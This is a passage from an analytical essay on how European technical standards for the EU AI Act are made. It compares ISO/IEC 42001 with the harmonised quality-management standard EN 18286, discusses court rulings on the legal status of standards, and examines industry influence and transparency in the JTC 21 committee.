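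Suppose a government agency uses software to detect benefit fraud, with the objective of cutting losses by 10%. The software wrongly stops payments to one claimant in 200. Under the Act's definition, this is a risk because those claimants may be unable to pay their rent. If the agency thinks only of its objective, the stopped payments matter to the extent they threaten the savings, perhaps through lawsuits or bad publicity. On that view, the chance that the software saves more than expected is also a risk, though a welcome one.

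The contrast is weaker in the full text of ISO/IEC 42001. When the agency analyses a risk, it must assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, so its files should cover the effects on claimants. But it judges those consequences against criteria it wrote itself. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the provider must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an authority can order changes if it disagrees.

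The difference has had legal consequences. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet this requirement and found it unsuitable. The Commission cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and a difference in overall objective between the Act's management system and the standard's.

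The Commission's answer did not explain these differences, but they are fairly clear from the texts. An Article 17 system exists to ensure that a provider complies with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", and legal compliance is one of several things the organisation must take into account.

The Commission was right to reject ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for presuming conformity with the Act, because the standard lets organisations choose their own definition of risk. The best argument against the Commission's conclusion comes from a note in clause 6, which tells organisations to adopt a view of risk that suits their context and gives as an example the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety standards. That definition is almost identical to the Act's, so a careful provider could follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still manage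 risk in the Act's sense. But a presumption of conformity would also benefit companies that followed the standard with a different definition.

The Commission also has a checklist for standards that companies want to use as evidence of compliance with EU law. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably do badly on all three, because it leaves much to the organisation and contains no product tests. But the last criterion fits Article 17 poorly, since any quality management system is about how a company works.

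The European standards body CEN nevertheless adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, without changes, on 13 March 2026. It is still not a harmonised standard, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC have written a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. This is a problem for the International Chamber of Commerce's suggestion that governments treat conformity with a standard as conformity with the law, because two texts can use the same word for different things, and a company could hold a valid certificate without having done what the law requires.

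### Studies of larger collections

A close reading of one standard does not show whether it is typical. For her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) conducted a quantitative analysis of 436 AI ethics charters. Gornet found that some principles remained specific to certain kinds of organisation, while others had spread through the whole collection. She also found that organisations used charters to communicate and exert influence.

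Gornet's more important claim is that standards "loop back to ethics charters". She argues that standards bodies avoid difficult choices about values by writing at a high level, so their standards repeat the charters' content and are too imprecise to show a company how to comply. The analysis of charters cannot establish this by itself, because it does not measure what standards contain. She also draws on her study of how the charters, the AI Act and standards work together, and on interviews with European committee members. When she finished the thesis in early 2025, the main European standards were still drafts, so her warning that they might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements was a prediction.

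ISO/IEC 42001 partly fits the loop-back thesis. Annex C, with its one-paragraph entries on accountability, fairness, privacy and safety, reads like a charter. The rest of the standard requires internal audits, event logs and written reasons for leaving out a safeguard, which charters rarely do. The standard adds a good deal of precision about how to run an organisation but very little about what its systems should achieve. Gornet proposes to remedy this by writing standards for particular uses, where a committee can be specific about the technology and the setting. That seems sensible for fairness, since a hospital and a bank have different reasons to worry about errors.

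Claims of omission call for caution, because a duty missing from ISO/IEC 42001 may appear in one of the many other AI standards. IEEE 7003, for example, is entirely about bias, though a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no obligation to look for it. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by Britain's Alan Turing Institute. ISO/IEC, the engineering association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each account for more than 50. Some entries are successive versions of the same standard, so the true total is lower. The chapter sorts the entries by domain, topic, type and issuing body but does not compare their content with any principle, so the count cannot show how much of the principles the standards leave out.

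Schiff also suggests why substitution is not always a loss. Bias can mean anything from unequal false positive rates to the effects of historical discrimination, and no set of numbers is likely to capture all of that. Standards bodies therefore have to choose between guidance too vague to apply and checklists that ignore context. As a compromise, Schiff proposes using numbers where they work, as with carbon emissions, and requiring a process, such as a human rights assessment, where they do not. On this view, a duty to assess impacts may be the best rule available for some parts of fairness. Schiff accepts that such duties are easier to dilute and harder to compare between companies. They do more for the people affected when someone outside the company can read the results, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require companies to give outsiders access.

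Readers of a standard with no fairness threshold can't tell from the text whether its committee rejected one, failed to agree on one or never discussed it. The interviews by Roberts and Ziosi suggest some reasons why such thresholds are missing. Standards bodies expect members to argue on technical grounds, which works better for the dimensions of a shipping container than for a dispute about justice. Countries also have different equality laws. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. If software invites 50% of men and 35% of women to interview, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. One interviewee said that deploying a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in Britain. Including any such number in an international standard could therefore make it unusable in some committee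 members' countries.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on well-understood problems and general management practices. Because an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, they think faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons, should supply the detailed tests. If they did, it would be reasonable for ISO/IEC 42001 to stay vague. For now, however, an organisation can meet every requirement of the standard without running any of those tests, unless a law, a customer or its own risk assessment requires one.

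## How an EU standard gains legal force, and what the first one covers

Following a European standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only once the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001. Citation is the last step in a procedure that dates from 1985 and also applies to products such as toys and lifts. Under this procedure, legislators write only the *essential requirements*, which are the results a product must achieve, and leave the technical details to European standards bodies.

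Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the essential requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some are barely more precise than the OECD principles. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, so its practical meaning depends heavily on the standards.

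### From request to presumption

The European Commission described the procedure in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman:

1. The Commission sends a standards body a formal request that lists the subjects the standards must address. It sent CEN and CENELEC one for AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that follows the adopted text.
2. A committee of experts writes the drafts. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers by February 2026. They explain the law to the experts but do not vote or write text.
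3. CEN and CENELEC send each draft out for a *public enquiry*, in which any interested party can comment. The committee revises the text, and the national members of CEN and CENELEC then vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.
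6. From then on, authorities presume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

Authorities can still rebut the presumption with evidence that a system breaks the law. Providers, the Act's term for those who develop an AI system and put it on the market, can ignore the standard and show compliance in another way, but for most of them this means more work and less certainty. Some biometric systems would then also need an outside assessment, because the Act lets providers assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

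Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, including ones that do too little to protect fundamental rights. Systems that follow these rules are also presumed to conform. The rules are somewhat stricter than a harmonised standard, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

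Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally to a harmonised standard that does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so it rules on a challenge to its own decision to cite the standard. Companies, consumer groups and people harmed by an AI system cannot start this procedure themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

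### Two rulings on the legal status of standards

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. The ruling largely settled a long-standing question about whether documents written by private standards bodies could be law. An Irish builder had sued the supplier of stone fill after floors cracked in a Dublin youth centre, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard that applied to the stone. The Court of Justice held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law.

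The Court of Justice relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including what it called "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. The European Commission accepts this responsibility and has since revised its template for requests, written guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved citations to the legislation series of the Official Journal. But it says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the right procedure and complies with the law. The Commission can therefore reject a standard but cannot write the technical content itself, unless it turns to common specifications.

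The *James Elliott* ruling also limited the legal effect of a presumption. The presumption did not bind the Irish court when it decided, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was fit for use. A company that follows a standard can therefore satisfy the authorities and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

The second ruling concerned public access to standards. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell them. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the groups. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because people must have free access to the law.

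The Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly. It argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that releasing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on such documents. According to the case page for the European Commission's reply, the inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman still called for more openness from the standards bodies.

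The Commission's distinction makes legal sense, since a draft binds nobody. But it means people get free access only after the committee has made its choices. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the enquiry does not show them who proposed a requirement or who had it removed.

The rules may soon change. According to Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, with transparency and participation requirements and provisions on common specifications. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and supports the proposal. She cites continuing uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards as one reason for the reform, which suggests that the two rulings left much unresolved.

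### What the Commission checks

The Commission assesses AI standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, so the standards bodies helped set the criteria for their own work. Under three of the criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product rather than the company. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably do badly on all three. Two other criteria concern the law. A standard should be coherent with EU legislation, and it should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them inappropriately.

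For a lift or a toy, these criteria work well together. The law requires that a toy not choke a child, the standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder, and any laboratory can check whether a part fits inside it. In setting those dimensions, the committee has made a technical judgment about children's throats, which few people would call an interpretation of the law.

Fairness is harder because two of the criteria conflict. If a committee sets one measure and one limit for hiring software, it is in effect interpreting discrimination law, but if it lets each provider choose, it leaves room for arbitrary choices. It could avoid both problems only if the law already set the limit, which it does not. The checklist therefore gives the committee a reason to write procedural requirements, such as recording the chosen measure, even though it also discourages them.

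In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and research centre tested all the draft standards for the AI Act against this checklist. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. If the scope of several standards is unclear, a provider cannot tell which ones it needs, and if two standards overlap, it may have to meet different requirements on the same subject. The Commission named no individual draft in its summary and gave no examples.

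### What EN 18286 requires

The first standard to complete the procedure was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and the start of its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Every harmonised standard has an Annex ZA that links its clauses to the legal provisions it aims to cover, and the presumption of conformity applies only to those provisions. In the October 2025 draft, the committee labelled this annex informative, although it matters more to the standard's legal effect than most of the normative text.

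That draft, which CEN and CENELEC sent out for public enquiry, shows how the standard works. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the draft's contents list and opening clauses. The committee could still change the wording before the June vote.

| Clause in the draft | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Legal requirements, scope, strategy for compliance |
| 5. Management responsibility | Quality policy, roles and authority |
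| 6. Planning | Risks to the management system itself, quality objectives |
| 7. Support | Resources, competence, communication |
| 8. Product realization | Risks, design, testing, data, product documentation |
| 9. Operation and control | Suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents |
| 10. Performance evaluation | Review and improvement |

Clauses 8 and 9 take up more than half the pages of requirements in the draft of EN 18286. Much of the comparable material in ISO/IEC 42001 is in the optional controls of Annex A, but the draft puts it in the main clauses.

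The draft defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". The committee adapted this from ISO's general vocabulary, which treats quality as a matter of degree and includes customers' expectations. It dropped the word "degree" and added "regulatory". Under the new definition, a system that complies with the AI Act has good quality even if it doesn't satisfy its customers.

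This definition fixes the main defect the Commission saw in ISO/IEC 42001, which is that it serves an organisation's own objectives. But it also leaves the standard with the Act's weaknesses. If the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, a provider can give its staff measurable targets for meeting that requirement, but the definition does not help it decide which level is appropriate.

The draft defines risk almost exactly as the Act does, and harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights. To judge how severe such interference is, a provider must consider how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, and whether it affects children or other especially vulnerable people.

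The committee took these definitions from another of its drafts, prEN 18228 on risk management, which was then at an early stage. EN 18286 gained legal force first. This illustrates the problem the Commission had identified in how the standards fit together, because providers need to manage risk before the standard that explains how to do so is ready.

### Consulting the people affected

Annex A of the draft of EN 18286 describes procedures for consulting interested parties about fundamental rights and for estimating the effect on the people concerned, but the annex is informative. A note to one of the definitions states that checks on fundamental rights "can include" consultation with people who may be affected, or with civil society groups on their behalf. Neither passage requires a provider to consult anyone.

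The company that sells a city its software for ranking social housing applicants could therefore follow the draft's requirements without meeting any applicants. Its software is probably high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for essential services. Under the draft, the company would have to consider harm to applicants' rights and might have to deal with complaints, but it could rely on its own staff to work out what the harm might be.

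The committee is only partly responsible for this deferral. The Act mentions involving outside stakeholders only in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, and only "when relevant". By putting consultation in guidance, the committee roughly matched the strength of the Act's wording. Requiring it would have gone further than the law, and the checklist discourages committees from adding their own interpretation.

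The applicant's ability to challenge a result is a different case because the relevant duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which in the housing example is the city. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from that organisation of certain decisions that a high-risk system has influenced. A standard on how software companies manage quality can omit this right without being weaker, provided the city receives the information it needs to explain its decision.

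### EN 18286 against the Commission's checklist

The Commission accepted EN 18286 as good enough by citing it. The standard meets some of the Commission's criteria much better than others, judging by the October 2025 draft.

The standard does best on coherence with EU law. The committee copied the Act's definitions of an AI system, a provider and foreseeable misuse almost word for word. The copying means the standard meets the criterion against unsuitable repetition less well, but using different definitions would have been worse. Most of the changes are small. For example, "may" becomes "can" in the definition of an AI system, because the two verbs have different meanings in standards.

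The criterion on arbitrary choices is more troublesome. To comply with each essential requirement, a provider can follow harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, or its own technical solution. In the draft's example, a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors uses a method it developed itself after a detailed risk assessment. This freedom reflects the Act, which makes standards voluntary. It is narrower than the freedom in ISO/IEC 42001, because the law sets the goal and the provider chooses only the means of compliance. But where the goal is vague, the choice of means largely determines the result.

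The draft largely leaves reproducible tests to other standards. Two auditors should agree on whether a provider has a written compliance strategy, since the draft requires one, but they may well disagree on whether it is adequate. The draft defines verification as confirmation through "objective evidence", which, according to a note, can come from reviewing documents. This suits inspection firms, which have reasons to prefer documents to site visits, and it is where document review is most likely to replace direct inspection.

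EN 18286 cannot really meet the criterion that requirements should concern the product and not the company, since the draft has clauses on management responsibility, resources and staff competence. The Commission cited the standard anyway, and refusing would have been unreasonable given the subject of Article 17. Officials use the checklist as a guide and adapt it to the subject. The Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore cannot have been simply that it is a management standard, because EN 18286 is one too.

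CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promised consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". EN 18286 may help by requiring providers to assign responsibility, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. But a management system cannot determine how accurate or fair a particular product must be, and the presumption of conformity with Article 17 does not cover those questions.

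### How late standards helped to postpone the law

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices. EU legislators postponed both dates in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

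The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden of compliance to the "delayed preparation of standards" and to national governments' delay in setting up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act requires. The standards bodies were therefore only partly responsible for holding up the law, but legislators plainly did not want the duties to start without standards.

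The duties in the Act did not depend on standards. Legislators write essential requirements so that authorities can assess a product even when no harmonised standard exists, as the draft of EN 18286 notes. But without standards, each provider would have had to work out what "appropriate" accuracy meant and hope that the authorities agreed. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, while small ones may delay their products or leave the market. Legislators could have asked the Commission for common specifications instead, but writing those would also have taken time.

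Waiting leaves the people affected by high-risk systems without the Act's protections for longer. It may also give companies that take part in drafting a reason to work slowly, although a delay alone does not show that any did. Mueller and Yoo's argument that standards bodies can move faster than governments looks weak here. The EU proposed, negotiated and adopted an amendment between November 2025 and July 2026, while the committee, which had received its first request in 2023, was still finishing its first standard. It would be fairer to compare the committee with officials writing equally detailed rules, who might have been just as slow.

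Smaller providers may need EN 18286 less than its publicity suggests. The Act already let microenterprises, the smallest firms, meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. The 2026 amendment extends this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises, which make up most companies in the EU. The full standard will matter most to larger providers and to small ones whose customers insist on it.

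In October 2026, the Commission cited EN 18286, the first AI Act standard it had cited. CEN-CENELEC describe it as one of the first parts of a wider set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The amendment calls on the Commission to request further documents for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, such as the rules on medical devices. These documents are supposed to build on standards already cited under both laws, so most will have to wait until the basic AI standards are ready.

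The housing software company can now follow a cited standard when it assigns responsibilities, keeps records and plans how to monitor its product. It still has to decide for itself how accurate the rankings should be, which groups to compare and how large a difference between them is acceptable. If the standards on those subjects arrive shortly before December 2027, it will have little time to change a product it has already built.

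## Committee records and interviews: who writes the European standards

The text of EN 18286 does not show why JTC 21, the joint committee that wrote the standard, put consultation with the people affected in an informative annex, or whether anyone argued for making it compulsory. Finding out would require evidence from inside the committee, which keeps most of its records confidential. Outsiders have two conflicting counts of its members, interviews with some of them, and correspondence from a European Ombudsman inquiry.

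### How JTC 21 works

The fullest public account of the committee is *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Experts write the drafts in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations take the strategic decisions and vote. Each delegation comes from a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, whose members first agree on a position in a "mirror committee". The head of the delegation must present that position, even if they disagree with it.

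Companies join by paying a fee to a national body, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries, who all turned out to have the same line manager, gave the impression of consensus by making much the same point.

The working groups normally decide by consensus rather than by vote. In standards bodies, consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a major point, so an expert from a small charity can hold up a clause by continuing to object. But to do so, that expert has to read the drafts and attend the meetings, which is much easier for a company with several people on the committee.

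Five of the European Commission's seven non-voting observers come from the unit that supervises the AI Act. The Commission says their presence helps it spot early any problems that would otherwise lead it to reject a finished standard. The experts have good reason to listen to the observers because the Commission could reject their work.

The number of people who write the standards is hard to establish. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in January 2025. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) refers to contributions from over 1,000, but this figure includes people in the national bodies. Many of the people counted may do little. National AI committees can list dozens of members, but an officer in one of them told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote any of it.

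### What outsiders can see

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that take part. In their code of conduct, the two bodies also ask participants not to reveal who else attended a meeting or whom those people work for. Minutes and a list of members are kept on an online platform, but the list gives only the national body that appointed each expert. Consultants do not have to name the clients who pay them, so even other members may not know whose interests they represent.

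In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission cited data protection and copyright as grounds for withholding the minutes and the list from the public. It added that anyone could ask to join through a national body and read the documents that way. But an expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access took nine months. The copyright argument is also weak for affiliations, because a list of employers contains no text that CEN or CENELEC could sell.

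JTC 21 publishes more than most standards committees. It has its own website, and in autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, released a dashboard of several dozen work items. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) announced a plenary meeting in Copenhagen that November and a later report on the discussions. Such reports can show what the committee is working on, but the confidentiality rules prevent them from attributing a proposal to a particular company.

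In August 2025 the European Commission's digital department refused a request for the committee's minutes and its experts' affiliations, saying that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials in the AI Act unit, and a few elsewhere, could open the committee's folders on the platform. The two statements are compatible if reading a file on someone else's platform does not count as holding it. In that case, though, the public's right of access to EU documents depends on where a file is stored, even when officials can consult it for their work.

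### Two counts of the same committee

Because there was no public list of the people involved in JTC21, Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar sources. They identified 143 people.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
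| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Those from American firms were concentrated in a few multinationals, with four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. Most European companies had one representative.

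By contrast, the European Commission says that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. It cites the results of a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness, chaired by ETUC, sent to members in March 2025. The results are on the committee's platform, and the Commission did not say how many people replied or how large each group was.

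Both counts could be accurate under their own labels, because classifying a few people differently would reverse the majority. Suppose all 29 people in the last row of the table belong to the groups that the questionnaire counted together. Then 65 of the 143 people fall outside companies and consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as "independent", that number would rise to 72, a narrow majority. If all 24 did, it would reach 89, or 62%.

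The difference could also come from who answered. Suppose a committee had 110 members from industry and 90 from elsewhere, and 40% of the first group and 60% of the second returned a questionnaire about inclusiveness. Industry would supply 44 replies and everyone else 54, so industry would be a minority of respondents despite its majority on the committee. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more likely to reply, but without the response rates this is a guess.

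Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership. The list may also overstate the share of consultants, who can win clients by advertising their committee work on LinkedIn, whereas civil servants gain little from doing so. The organisation therefore seems too confident when it says it sees no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to report themselves.

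The European Commission has described the committee in both ways. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority, while noting that it had no official statistics. In February 2026 it cited the questionnaire. Membership may have changed in between, but the two figures are not comparable enough to show a trend.

The counts conflict less on civil society than they seem to, because the questionnaire result combines four groups and is compatible with a committee in which only 9% of experts come from civil society. The civil society share matters more to how well people affected by AI are represented than whether industry makes up more than half of the committee.

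National delegations hold the votes, and the evidence about them is better because a few national bodies publish their membership lists. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the French mirror committee came from industry, 18% from research and 4% from civil society. The British committee, which still takes part in European standards work after Brexit, had 89 members, with over half from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. These are only three countries, but in all of them industry has a stronger position than the questionnaire suggests for the committee as a whole.

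### The case for industry experts, and money for everyone else

The European Commission does not regard a large industry presence as a fault, because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and most of the organisations that will use the standards are companies. This reasoning is persuasive for something like event logs, where an engineer knows what a system can record and at what cost, but less so for deciding how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable. Building the system gives an engineer no special authority on that question.

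The Commission used a similar argument against a proposal that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude any company that sells AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy all of the rules, but it does not explain why experts should not disclose their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

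EU law also tries to balance the process with public money. It recognises four organisations that represent interests with fewer resources. They can join the discussions but cannot vote. The European Commission gave the average yearly grant for each, which covers its work on all standards and not just AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
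| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

EU funding has given these organisations a real presence in the standards work. ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards, rather than a large technology company, leads the group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which developed EN 18286. ECOS, by contrast, seems mostly to monitor the AI work. The Commission's evaluation found that the funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

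The sums look small when spread over every product that European standards cover. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering feedback while taking an active part in meetings was a full-time job. None of the four organisations specifically represents people who face discrimination or apply for public benefits. Groups such as Equinet, a network of equality bodies, take part in JTC 21 but are not among the four.

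### What committee members describe

*A peek into European standards making for AI* reports the most systematic interviews, and the last part of Gornet's thesis draws on its fieldwork. The researchers attended committee meetings, collected information on the participants and interviewed 16 standards experts. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers prepared topics but let the experts raise their own.

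Gornet found that experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. One person could follow risk management while a colleague followed data quality. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part. The difference matters more in JTC 21 than in a committee with a single document, because the AI standards refer to one another and someone who follows only one may miss a definition agreed in another.

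Gornet also found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards quickly. Corporate influence is therefore only one possible reason for a committee to use a vague word like "appropriate" in a standard. Its members may also not know what a right to non-discrimination requires of software, and not have time to find out.

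The sixteen interviewees are a small part of the committee, and people who agree to an interview may have stronger views than those who decline. The finding about resources is still fairly secure, because Corporate Europe Observatory heard the same from its own interviewees, including Hallensleben, the committee's chair. The two sets of interviews are not fully independent, since some people may have taken part in both. Both sets also rely on members' accounts of their own experience, and an expert who feels ignored may still have changed the text.

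### Why the standards were late

The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, which was one reason the AI Act's high-risk duties were postponed. The best-documented cause of the missed deadline is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that large American technology companies pushed for the committee to adopt it as the Act's quality management standard. Other experts objected that it dealt with organisations and their processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The two sides eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

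Some interviewees suspected that companies caused such delays on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. The motive is plausible, but nobody has produced a document or a first-hand account of such a plan. Companies that sell in Europe also have a reason to want the standards early, because without the standards they must guess how authorities will interpret the law.

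A simpler explanation is a shortage of people. As the target dates approached, Lauriane Aufrant, a committee expert with EU funding, wrote that there were not enough experts to cover everything the Commission had asked for. Aufrant also described a dilemma that more people would not solve. Small firms may struggle to understand a large number of standards, but if the committee writes fewer and leaves gaps, firms whose products fall into them will have no standard to follow.

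The Commission also contributed to the problem by sending its first request before legislators had settled the text of the Act, and by asking a product safety system to deal with fundamental rights for the first time.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up delayed drafts by giving them to a small drafting group and skipping some of the usual steps. A few people can settle wording much faster than a full working group. The objection is that civil society has most of its influence in working groups, because it has no vote later. A small group also favours experts whose employers can release them for weeks of intensive drafting. Gornet (2024), in *Regulation through standardisation*, had warned that the Commission's tight schedule was likely to strengthen industrial and international influence on the standards.

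The harm from the shortcuts depends on which steps each standard skipped. EN 18286 still went through a public enquiry and a formal vote, so outsiders could comment and national bodies could have rejected it. But people who comment on a finished draft have less influence than those who help write it, particularly when a deadline gives the committee a reason to avoid large changes.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

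Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the process of writing them should be as open as lawmaking is required to be. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

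The European Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter that put questions to the Commission and listed documents to inspect (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied in February 2026. By April the Ombudsman considered that the reply had clarified how officials monitored the committee, but that important questions about transparency remained. Her team asked to meet Commission staff before mid-June, mainly to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

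On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), this was because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

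The Ombudsman examined only whether the Commission had behaved properly towards CEN and CENELEC, because both are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit. This result does not show that the process is open, since a committee can remain closed to the public while the Commission supervises it correctly.

The Commission can put some pressure on the standards bodies. It pays part of their costs, and its request for AI standards already requires them to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation. It could ask for a breakdown of affiliations in those reports and publish the totals without identifying anyone. If it demanded much more, CEN and CENELEC could refuse the next request, and the Commission would have to write common specifications itself. Its control over them is therefore weaker in practice than the Court of Justice's phrase "detailed monitoring"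 suggests. The proposed regulation on standardisation would put transparency requirements into law, which would reduce the need to bargain over each request.

### Influence on the text

The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 did not get it, despite their advantage in numbers. They had experts in several delegations, and a Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. The committee instead wrote a separate standard, and its October 2025 draft defined risk almost exactly as the Act does. The Commission had made clear by January 2025 that it considered ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for the Act. The Commission's power to refuse citation probably influenced the outcome more than the number of people on either side.

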